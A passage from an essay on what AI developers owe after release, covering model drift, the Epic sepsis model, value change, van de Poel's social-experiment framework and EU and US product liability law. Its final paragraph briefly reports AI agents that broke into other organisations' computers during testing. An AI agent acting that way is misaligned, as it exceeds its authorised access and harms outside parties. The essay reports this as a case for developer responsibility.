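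To find out how often this happens, Chauvin and colleagues developed a very cheap test. A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The researchers send the model the single letter "x" and record the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of its reply. These vary a little even if nobody has changed anything, so the researchers repeat the request and compare averages:

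*S* = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They then randomly shuffle the "before" and "after" readings many times. If shuffling rarely produces an *S* as large as the real one, something has probably changed. In experiments on small models, this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents.

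Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of those companies, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers got better or worse, so we don't know how many of the changes did harm. It also works only if the provider reveals the model's output probabilities, which were available for 23 per cent of the available endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models. The findings do show that customers can't assume a model will stay the same.

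Even the developer may not notice a change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that run the models, not in the models themselves. One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and at first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August the company made a routine change to how it spread the load between servers, and two days later the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.

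Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read conversations, also made the bugs harder to find. The rules are good ones, but they mean that a developer may depend on its users to report changes in a system.

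### Whether freezing the software would help

Developers could stop changing systems after release. A *frozen* system doesn't learn in use and receives no updates, so people can test it once and keep the version they tested. Freezing the model would have prevented the GPT-4o episode. Freezing the servers and instructions as well would also prevent faults like Anthropic's and changes like those to Grok. A contract can forbid customers to fine-tune the model, but the developer can't easily enforce this once customers have their own copies.

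But freezing a system does nothing about drift, people's habits, new uses or changing values. Drift alone can make a good tool much less useful. Suppose a hospital screens patients for a dangerous infection with software that has 90 per cent *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 90 per cent of infected patients, and 90 per cent *specificity*, meaning it correctly leaves 90 per cent of uninfected patients unflagged. At first the hospital screens only patients its doctors are worried about, 10 per cent of whom are infected. Out of 1,000 patients, the software flags 90 of the 100 who are infected and 90 of the 900 who aren't, so half of its 180 alarms are correct.

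The hospital then decides to screen everyone it admits, and only 2 per cent of these patients have the infection. Now 20 patients in 1,000 are infected, and the software flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 116 alarms are right, or about 15.5 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who have the condition:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

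The software hasn't changed, and it separates infected from uninfected patients as well as it did before. It now misses 2 infected patients per 1,000 instead of 10, so the absence of an alarm is slightly more reassuring. But a nurse who used to find an infection at every second alarm now finds one at about every sixth. If she reasonably starts to answer alarms more slowly, infected patients will wait longer. So the ward, which includes the nurse, tracks infection less well even though the software tracks it as well as before. The manager who approved the tool when half its alarms were right may not know about this change.

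### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18 per cent of all patients.

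Epic's sepsis prediction model tracked the wrong thing from the start, so its lower-than-claimed accuracy should not be called drift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic relied on billing codes to identify sepsis and counted it as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a doctor had acted. Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition, but a warning isn't much use to a doctor who has already ordered the antibiotics.

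The same model's patients did change suddenly when Covid-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before the first Covid-19 case with alerts in the three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but alerts per day rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

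Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set the new version to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of its alarms were right.

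The calculation above holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but differences between sites complicate it. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 20 per cent of alarms were right, compared with 13 per cent at Michigan, because patients without sepsis set off the alarm less often at MetroHealth. The calculation would have predicted the lowest share of correct alarms at MetroHealth, which had the lowest rate of sepsis. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan had to raise an alarm at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. A hospital therefore can't predict the model's performance from its sepsis rate alone. It has to measure performance there and repeat the measurement when its patients change.

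Measuring a model's accuracy can be difficult once doctors have adapted to it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts doctors to order them, some false alarms will look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise after hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests the effect was small.

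### Decay in systems that nobody changed

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against relying on freezing a system. The study covered four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. The systems predicted sudden deterioration, sepsis, a diagnosis in outpatients, and bad outcomes after a scan. Nobody altered the models, their inputs, alarm thresholds or intended use during that time.

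All four systems got worse, especially in *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent of them should fall ill. Researchers summarise this with a slope, which should be close to 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. For the system that predicted deterioration, the slope was 1.01 in tests before release, 0.88 in the first six months of use and 0.71 afterwards. Its AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 at first, and then to 0.78, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. The system that worked from scans had a smaller decline in calibration, but its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

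The decline in the model's performance was associated with missing and late data, such as vital signs that staff hadn't yet entered when the model made its prediction. Changes in patient demographics had little to do with it. This kind of drift comes from how a hospital works, and the developer can't see it without the hospital's data.

The decline has other possible explanations. Models often do better in approval tests than in practice, but this can explain only the first drop, not the further decline after six months. Some of the decline might also reflect successful treatment, because when ward staff act on a warning and the patient recovers, the model's prediction looks wrong. Kopanitsa notes that using a model can influence the outcomes researchers judge it by, which makes this hard to rule out. The study also has a single author, covers one organisation and doesn't identify the systems,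 so other researchers should check whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

*High Time for Pathology AI* describes model decay as a risk, not a certainty. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues, which found that performance worsened over time in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of models and data sets, but it warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will fail.

### When values change

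A system can also stop serving the right reasons because people's values change. According to van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022), a new value can appear in a society, people can come to understand an old one differently, its importance relative to other values can change, or more or fewer people can hold it. Sometimes technology causes the change. Van de Poel's *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022) gives the example of explainability, which people came to treat as a value of its own because machine learning was so opaque. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* adds that truth and the prevention of harm became new values for online platforms after the rise of fake news and political polarisation.

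The hiring tool that gives no explanation for its scores might have seemed acceptable when employers first bought it. If applicants and the public later expect one, the tool no longer responds to a reason they think it should, even if its software and its applicants have not changed.

Whether a change in public opinion breaks tracking depends on which reasons count. On Veluwenkamp's view, a system has to track the reasons people ought to have, so a new opinion isn't enough to break it. If applicants were always entitled to an explanation, a tool that doesn't give one failed from the beginning, even if people have only now noticed. Van de Poel makes a related distinction between explaining why values have changed and judging whether the change is for the better. A developer therefore shouldn't simply follow opinion, which can change for the worse. But it has to keep listening to people after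 release to judge whether a new demand is justified.

van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, in *Value Change and Technological Design*, complain that methods for building values into technology tend to settle them once, during design. They point out that sustainability wasn't always a relevant value in the design of energy technology. Because nobody can fully predict such changes, van de Poel recommends anticipating them where possible, monitoring what new technologies do and making them easier to adjust. Permanent freezing would rule out that last option.

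Freezing an AI system also preserves any faults that testing missed. It makes sense while people test the system or when nobody can properly check an update, but somebody still has to decide when to replace the system. In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, although the second performed better at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared them.

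## Where the model of a finished product fails

Nobody expects the maker of a kettle sold in 2018 to keep an eye on it. The maker designed it, tested it and sold it, and if it gives someone an electric shock, the maker is responsible for the state it was in when it left the factory. It is tempting to think about Epic's first sepsis model, released in the same year, in the same way. This *product model* of responsibility depends on four assumptions:

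1. The maker's decisive choices end at release.
2. The thing then behaves the same way, apart from wear.
3. Control passes to the buyer.
4. Tests before release predict how it will perform in use.

A kettle fits all four fairly well. Its maker chose the heating element and the cut-off switch before selling it, and limescale changes it only slightly. The owner decides where to put it and when to boil water. A kettle that switches itself off in the laboratory will almost certainly do so in a kitchen.

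### Three systems that fit the model badly

AI systems depart from the product model in different ways, depending on who runs the software and who can change it.

| Assumption | Model hosted by its developer | Frozen medical software | Freely downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive choices end at release | False | Mostly true | Mostly true |
| Behaviour stays the same | False | True of the software, but not of its accuracy | True of the original file, but not of altered copies |
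| Control passes to the buyer | Mostly false | Partly true | True of everyone who has a copy |
| Tests predict performance | Only for a short time | Less and less | Only for the original model in uses like those tested |

A developer *hosts* a model when it runs the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, as with ChatGPT. OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then changed its instructions, then restored the earlier version within a week. Customers decide what to ask and can stop using the model, but they can't repair it and often can't tell that it has changed. It makes little sense to ask what state such a product was in on the day of sale, because each answer comes from whatever version the developer is running then.

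Suppose a hospital runs one fixed version of the X-ray software on its own computers. The same image will produce the same finding in five years, but the software's accuracy may still decline, as it did in Kopanitsa's four medical systems. Control is divided because the hospital decides whom to scan and whether to follow the findings, but only the developer can retrain the software. The developer has already made its main choices, but once it learns of a problem, leaving the old version in use is also a choice.

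Other developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. The developer can publish a better version later, but it can't switch off the old copies or make anyone replace them. So the finished-product model is nearly right here about choices and control. In one way it fits better than it does for kettles, because a kettle maker can issue a recall. But control passes to thousands of strangers, and some of them will fine-tune the model to remove its safety training. The developer's tests of the original are weak evidence of how those versions will behave.

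A developer that plans to publish weights therefore can't count on correcting its mistakes after release, so it has to be much surer beforehand than a developer that can withdraw a bad version overnight.

### Technology as a social experiment

If tests before release don't predict performance well enough, people will discover some of a technology's effects only by using it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) concludes that we should treat the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. After more than fifty years of nuclear power,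 engineers know a lot about running reactors but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years.

This proposal responds to the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know which changes it needs. By the time its effects are clear, society may depend on it so heavily that changing it is difficult.

One response is to predict the effects during design. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because some effects will surprise everyone and prediction can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming the planet. The alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. He takes this idea from Karl Popper, who favoured piecemeal social reform over revolution, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who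 thought governments mostly have to "muddle through".

In one respect, the dilemma affects hosted models less than most technologies, because developers can still change the software when millions of people are using it. But everything around the software becomes hard to change. For example, a hospital that has let its experienced X-ray readers go can't easily stop using the product that replaced them. The dilemma is about as bad as it can be with published weights, because developers lose the power to change the model on the day they start to learn how people use it.

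Van de Poel looked to medical research for rules about experimenting on people. He related the articles of three codes, the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule, to four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. He then adapted the results to technology, which produced sixteen conditions. He arranges them by principle, but they can also be arranged by stage of the experiment.

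- **Starting.** People have used up other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests, and can reasonably expect social benefits. Responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment are clear. The people affected know about it, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it. Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or particularly benefit.
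- **Continuing.** Somebody monitors the effects while respecting privacy. The experiment grows in deliberate steps, and those running it contain the risks as far as they reasonably can. They keep the set-up flexible, so that society doesn't become locked into the technology or less able to cope with surprises. The people affected have some influence, and the burdens and benefits are fairly shared.
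- **Stopping.** Those in charge are able and willing to change or end the experiment. People can withdraw from it. Harm is reversible, or else the victims receive compensation.

The list leaves out individual consent, which medical experiments normally require. Van de Poel argues that it may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, that one person could block something that would benefit everybody else if each of them had to agree, and that nobody can give informed consent to risks that are still unknown. He replaces individual consent with public approval and relies on conditions, such as fair sharing and the right to withdraw, to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people.

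By these standards, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o well but released it badly. The company gave the update to everyone in two days, when it could have given it to a small share of users for a few weeks. The X-ray software has a different problem, since a patient can hardly withdraw from it if the hospital has nobody else to read her X-ray.

Published weights fail the stopping conditions almost completely. Publishing them could still be justified, since van de Poel regards each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override. The benefit to independent researchers might be such a reason. But a developer could often host the model first and learn about its risks while withdrawal is still possible, so the condition about other ways of learning counts against publishing immediately.

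The framework doesn't specify how much benefit justifies how much risk, and hardly any chatbot has met its condition of approval by a democratic body. Van de Poel says it isn't a checklist and that people will have to argue about particular cases. One could also object that the word "experiment" flatters companies, because a proper experiment involves planning what to measure and recording the results, and many product releases involve neither. Van de Poel would largely agree. He thinks introducing a new technology is an experiment whether or not anyone runs it responsibly, and the conditions are meant to make it a responsible one.

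He also says that social experiments with technology usually have no single experimenter, because engineers, companies and governments all take part. This is less true of hosted AI, where the developer chooses who gets which version and can record and compare the results. The developer therefore resembles a medical researcher much more than a bridge builder does.

### How medicines and aircraft stay under supervision

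The philosopher John Danaher, discussing van de Poel's work on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), asks why nobody made Steve Jobs run trials before launching the iPhone, when we would have insisted on a decade of trials for a new cancer drug.

Even a decade of trials doesn't end the supervision of a medicine. The pill stays the same after approval, but knowledge about it grows, partly because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that the trial includes no case at all is

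0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

or about 74 per cent. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure. Companies therefore have to collect reports of side effects after approval, and regulators can add warnings, restrict a drug's use or take it off the market. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after American regulators had approved it, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

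Aviation has a similar system. A regulator approves the design, but airlines then inspect and maintain each aircraft and report faults, and the regulator can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. In March 2019 authorities around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. Software that pushed the aircraft's nose down played a central part in both crashes. American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in late 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the regulators set new training requirements for pilots.

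Frozen medical software is much like a drug, since the product stays the same while its makers and users learn more about it. Developers of hosted models, however, often change them while people are using them. A drug company can't alter pills that people have already bought, but the developer of a hosted model can repair or break every customer's version at once.

The comparison is weakest in how people notice harm. A plane crash is widely reported, but a missed fracture may look like an ordinary sprain for weeks, and an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly will probably never know. Oversight that relies on complaints, as side-effect reporting largely does, would miss much of this harm. Ten years of trials would also be excessive for a chatbot that helps with spreadsheets. Van de Poel's gradual approach is more practical because the size of each step can depend on the harm the technology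 might do.

### The case for calling AI a product

A maker's choices never ended entirely at release. Car makers recall cars with faulty airbags, and manufacturers often have a duty to warn customers about dangers they discover after the sale, so someone might object that nobody holds the product model in this simple form. But a recall usually concerns a fault that was there from the beginning, and it works only if owners hear about it and bring the product back, whereas OpenAI didn't need anyone to return GPT-4o. Duties to warn and recall suited makers who knew little about their products after the sale and could do little about them. A software company may know and be able to do much more.

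A more serious objection is that victims benefit when the law treats AI as a product. Liability for defective products is strict in many legal systems, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. If critics of the product model persuaded courts that AI is a continuing service, they might make things worse for the people they want to protect.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024 in Garcia v. Character Technologies. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she argued that the companies should be strictly liable for failing to prevent harm to minors from the foreseeable use of their products.

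Technology companies have responded to such claims by arguing that they provide services, and that product liability doesn't apply to services. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that people suing social media platforms answered this by focusing mostly on design choices, such as endless feeds and the lack of age checks, rather than on what users had posted. Chambers reports that Garcia applies the same reasoning to a chatbot.

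Garcia's complaint also went beyond the app's state at launch. K-12 Dive reports that she alleged the company knew its chatbots would harm minors and failed to redesign the app or warn about it. Character.AI was running the app the whole time and could have changed it on any day, whereas such an accusation would make little sense against a kettle maker who last saw the kettle years ago.

If the settlement holds, no jury will decide whether the app was defective. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. In February the legal commentator Clay Calvert (2026) still wrote in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that settlements might come soon,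 and he predicted prolonged litigation over chatbots.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Congress in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when those systems cause harm, according to an announcement from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue. The time limit for suing would be four years, and the bill would allow new lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, which the firm thinks may be unfair to companies.

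PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. So even under this bill, some victims would have to prove carelessness. The last ground also treats the product as finished when it is sold, and it isn't clear which sale counts for a chatbot that changes every month. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, joined the bill in March 2026, but PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still showed it in committee in June.

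The objection about victims is right that AI companies should face strict liability. But a legislature can keep strict liability for products without assuming that the maker's role ends at the sale, as the European Union has largely done.

### How European product liability has changed

*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985) requires a producer to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the producer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Much in this law depends on when the producer put the product into circulation. Courts have to take that time into account when they judge safety. The producer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist then, or that the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover it. A victim's rights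 end ten years after the product was put into circulation.

This rule made sense for products like kettles, but it could excuse an AI developer from responsibility for harm caused by its own updates. It was also uncertain whether software counted as a product.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the old product liability rules and explicitly includes software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, add that this applies whether a customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. Hosted models are therefore products too, and companies can't avoid liability by calling them services.

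Judges deciding whether a product is defective must now consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This contradicts Matthias's conclusion that the maker of a learning machine can't fairly be held liable for what the machine learns. If his robot dog learned to gallop and knocked over a child in the EU, the child's family could claim against the maker. The executive stranded on the 34th floor would still get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also doesn't cover discrimination alone, so it won't help an applicant whom a hiring tool has unfairly rejected.

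The European Union still allows the defence that a defect arose after release, but no longer for several kinds of defect within the manufacturer's control, including those due to software, updates, or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control in this sense if it supplies or authorises the updates, or is able to supply them. The defence based on scientific knowledge must now also account for knowledge that emerges while the product is still in the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still send updates can't rely on what scientists knew at release.

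This kind of control is much weaker than meaningful human control. A company has this control as long as it can send an update, even if nobody there understands what the software does. The weaker standard is acceptable in a law about compensation, which doesn't depend on blame.

A company might try to regain the old defence by giving up its ability to send updates. It would still be liable for defects present at release, and a court might decide that people are entitled to expect medical software to be repairable. But the European Union's legislators state in the recitals that the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, so this loophole is partly open. Other laws may require updates for particular products.

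Published weights are harder to classify. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and the recitals exclude "the mere source code of software", but neither passage mentions weights. A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, while the people who gave the model away are not. A company that published the weights commercially can be liable, but it may be able to use the defence about later defects against claims over versions that others have altered, since it didn't authorise those changes.

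### Which products the new rules cover

The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the date as 9 December, but a May 2026 correction made it one day earlier, so the rules also cover products first sold on the 9th. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for some time. An older product can also come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because the law then treats it as a new one.

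EU directives generally bind companies only once each country has put them into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had passed a law to implement the directive, while ten other countries had published drafts. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the 9 December deadline. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rights or argue about the old ones.

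The European Parliament is also divided over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software and AI as products. The Legal 500, in *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), expects the Commission's final report in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

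### A release in 2027, an update in 2031 and a harm in 2033

Suppose the X-ray company sells its software on 1 March 2027 to a hospital in an EU country that has put the directive into national law. On 1 June 2031 the company sends an update that makes the software better at wrists and worse at ankles. On 10 September 2033 the software misses a patient's broken ankle. She walks on it for weeks and is left with a permanent limp.

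Under the 1985 rules, the company could have argued that the defect arose in 2031, four years after it put the product into circulation. The patient might have replied that the update was a new product, but she would first have had to persuade the court that software counted as a product.

Under the new rules this defence fails, because the company supplied the update. The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update on ankles. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the software was defective unless the company proves otherwise. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect was likely. The company can't reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the doctor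 should have noticed the fracture.

Suppose instead that the company never sent an update, and the software became unsafe because the hospital bought new scanners. The defence fails again if an update was necessary to keep the software safe and the company could have supplied one. The result may be different if the company sent a safety update and the hospital never installed it, because the recitals treat the hospital's failure to install it as beyond the manufacturer's control.

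The patient has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or reasonably should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. There is also a final deadline, which depends on how large the update was:

| | Ordinary update in 2031 | Substantial modification in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| The period starts on | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2031 |
| Claims normally end after 10 years | 1 March 2037 | 1 June 2041 |
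| Claims for injuries slow to emerge end after 25 years | 1 March 2052 | 1 June 2056 |

If she learns everything she needs to know in January 2034, she has until January 2037 to sue. If she finds out about the defect only in June 2035, the three years would run until June 2038, but if the update was an ordinary one, her claim ends in March 2037. The 25-year period won't help her, because it is for people whose injury appeared too slowly for them to sue in time, and a broken ankle is apparent right away.

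An update is a *substantial modification* if product safety law classifies it as one. Where that law sets no threshold, the update must both change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. A change that the system learns in use can also count, and the new period then starts when that change happens. So a patient may need to know in some detail what an update changed to work out how long she has to sue.

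Oddly, the definition also means that many of the updates a careful developer foresees in its first risk assessment won't restart the ten years, because no other threshold applies to them. Suppose the company sends another ordinary update in 2036, and a defect in it injures someone in 2038. The claim under the directive would have expired in March 2037, before the injury. The victim could still sue for negligence under national law, but would have to prove that the company was at fault.

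## What developers owe after release

The new European rules settle who pays when the X-ray software harms someone, but they don't oblige its developer to watch how the software performs, tell anyone about a fault or send an update. A company could do none of this, compensate the victims afterwards and still comply. But most people would think the company was doing something wrong if it knew that the software was missing broken ankles.

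### Why the duty would continue

A developer usually created the risk, can still change the system, knows more about it than anyone else and keeps earning money from it. Because these facts tend to occur together, it is hard to tell which of them gives the developer a duty. Cases where only one is present make this easier to tell.

Suppose an engineer writes the X-ray software alone, sells it outright to a chain of hospitals and retires. She can't change it, earns nothing more from it, and after a few years the hospitals' staff understand it better than she does. If they find a fault and ask why she trained it as she did, she should check her old notes and tell them. She owes them that help, though from anyone else it would be a favour. But she can't repair software she has no access to, and it would be excessive to expect her to read medical journals for the rest of her life in case one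 mentions it. Creating the risk obliges her to do little more than help when harm appears.

Control over a system creates different duties. Suppose a university technician runs a free chatbot for students that someone else built, and a student shows her that it recommends dangerous doses of painkillers. She must switch it off, because she can do so in a minute and nobody else can. She doesn't have to retrain it or compensate the students it has already misled.

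Knowing more than a system's users about how it fails is enough to create a duty to warn them. The researchers at Michigan who tested Epic's sepsis model hadn't built it and had no say over its use in other hospitals. It would still have been wrong for them to keep quiet about how often it missed sepsis, though they didn't owe those hospitals a better model.

Profit is the weakest ground for a developer's duties after release. Someone who inherits a small royalty on every X-ray the software reads, and knows nothing about software, may owe an injured patient some of the money, but it would be odd to ask him to investigate. Profit mainly weakens an excuse, since a company that charges for every scan can't easily claim that checking the results is too expensive. The other grounds still apply to a developer that gives its chatbot away.

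### Responsibility without fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) proposes another ground for responsibility, which applies even if nobody is to blame. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a bystander might, we would think they didn't understand something about being parents.

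Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement*, where it is unclear where a person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The parents' choices helped make the child what it is. Developers likewise choose the training data, decide which behaviour to reward and judge when training is finished, so their agency is entangled with what the system later does. When the system causes harm, they should take on some of the duties that a guilty person would have. They might apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation, and change both the system and the way they build such systems. Kiener's strict answerability leads to similar conclusions but, unlike Goetze's entanglement, requires an earlier duty to guard against the harm.

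One of Goetze's examples separates entanglement from the other grounds. An employee may apologise for environmental damage her company caused, although she had no direct part in it. A new chief engineer who joins the X-ray company a year after it withdrew a faulty version would be in a similar position. She didn't create the fault and has nothing left to correct. If an injured patient writes to her, "that was before my time" is true but a poor answer. Goetze seems right about such cases. But entanglement gives her no reason to look for harm that nobody has reported, so it supports a duty to respond much better than a duty to monitor.

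Goetze also holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, which explains why parents owe more for their children than citizens owe for their governments. If this applies to companies, a firm that cares nothing for its products would owe less than a firm that is proud of them, which is a strange result. Goetze could reply that the professional role counts regardless of how the professional feels about it, since computing professionals are best placed to foresee and correct harm. That is a good reply, but it relies on their knowledge and control, which are already grounds for responsibility.

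Another worry is that companies might welcome responsibility without fault as a way to avoid blame. In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf accept that Goetze's idea fits some cases, but insist that developers must carefully anticipate problems with learning systems before releasing them and reduce the risks. A developer that hasn't done so is more directly accountable than the word "vicarious" implies.

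Goetze thinks entanglement entitles developers to some credit for the good their systems do, like the parents of an exemplary child. Companies may find this uncomfortable, because a company that accepts praise when its model helps doctors can hardly deny its connection to the model when it hurts a patient.

### What the duty consists of

All five grounds usually apply at once to the developer of a hosted model, so the developer owes more than the engineer, the technician, the researchers or the heir. Its obligations depend largely on what it would need to do to stop the harm.

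Developers must start by monitoring the system, because they can't correct a fault they haven't noticed. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, an essay by the consultant Alexandra Frye on the Blog of the APA, uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between things we know we don't know and things we can't yet imagine. Developers already know that accuracy can fall when conditions change, that chatbots make things up and that people change their habits around a machine. They know enough to watch for all three, even though they don't know when or where they will happen.

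The developer is often the only party that can detect a rare fault. Suppose the X-ray software makes a particular serious mistake once in 1,000 scans. A hospital that does 500 scans a month will encounter it about once every two months and may assume it was bad luck. If 200 such hospitals use the software, the mistake happens about 100 times a month, and a developer that collects their reports will soon find the pattern.

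The developer then has to investigate. A cluster of missed fractures might come from an update, a new scanner or a group of doctors who have stopped looking carefully, and each needs a different remedy. Meanwhile, the developer should warn the hospitals. A warning carries little risk and lets people protect themselves, so it doesn't need much evidence, and a developer that waits for certainty will usually warn them too late. Correcting the software requires more evidence, because a hasty repair can introduce a new fault.

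If the developer can't correct a fault quickly, it may have to restrict the software or withdraw it, but withdrawal can do more harm than continued use. Suppose that each month the software catches 50 fractures that doctors would have missed, but leads them to miss 20 that they would have caught. Withdrawing it would leave 30 more patients a month with a missed fracture. Suppose also that ankles account for 15 of the 20 mistakes but only 5 of the 50 catches. If the developer switches the software off for ankles alone, it still catches 45 extra fractures and causes only 5 misses, a net gain of 40. To make this choice, the developer has to monitor the software closely enough to know that most of the mistakes involve ankles.

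Even a careful developer won't foresee every harm. Frye reports business ethicist Daryl Koehn's view that we should judge a company less harshly for consequences it couldn't have foreseen. On this view, the company still has a duty to repair the damage quickly, communicate openly, compensate people fairly and make the harm less likely to recur.

### Agents that escaped their tests

A developer creates risks, has control and knows more than outsiders from the moment it starts training a system, so these grounds for responsibility apply even if it never sells the system. In 2026, for example, two companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers during testing. The people affected weren't using a product, and the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release.

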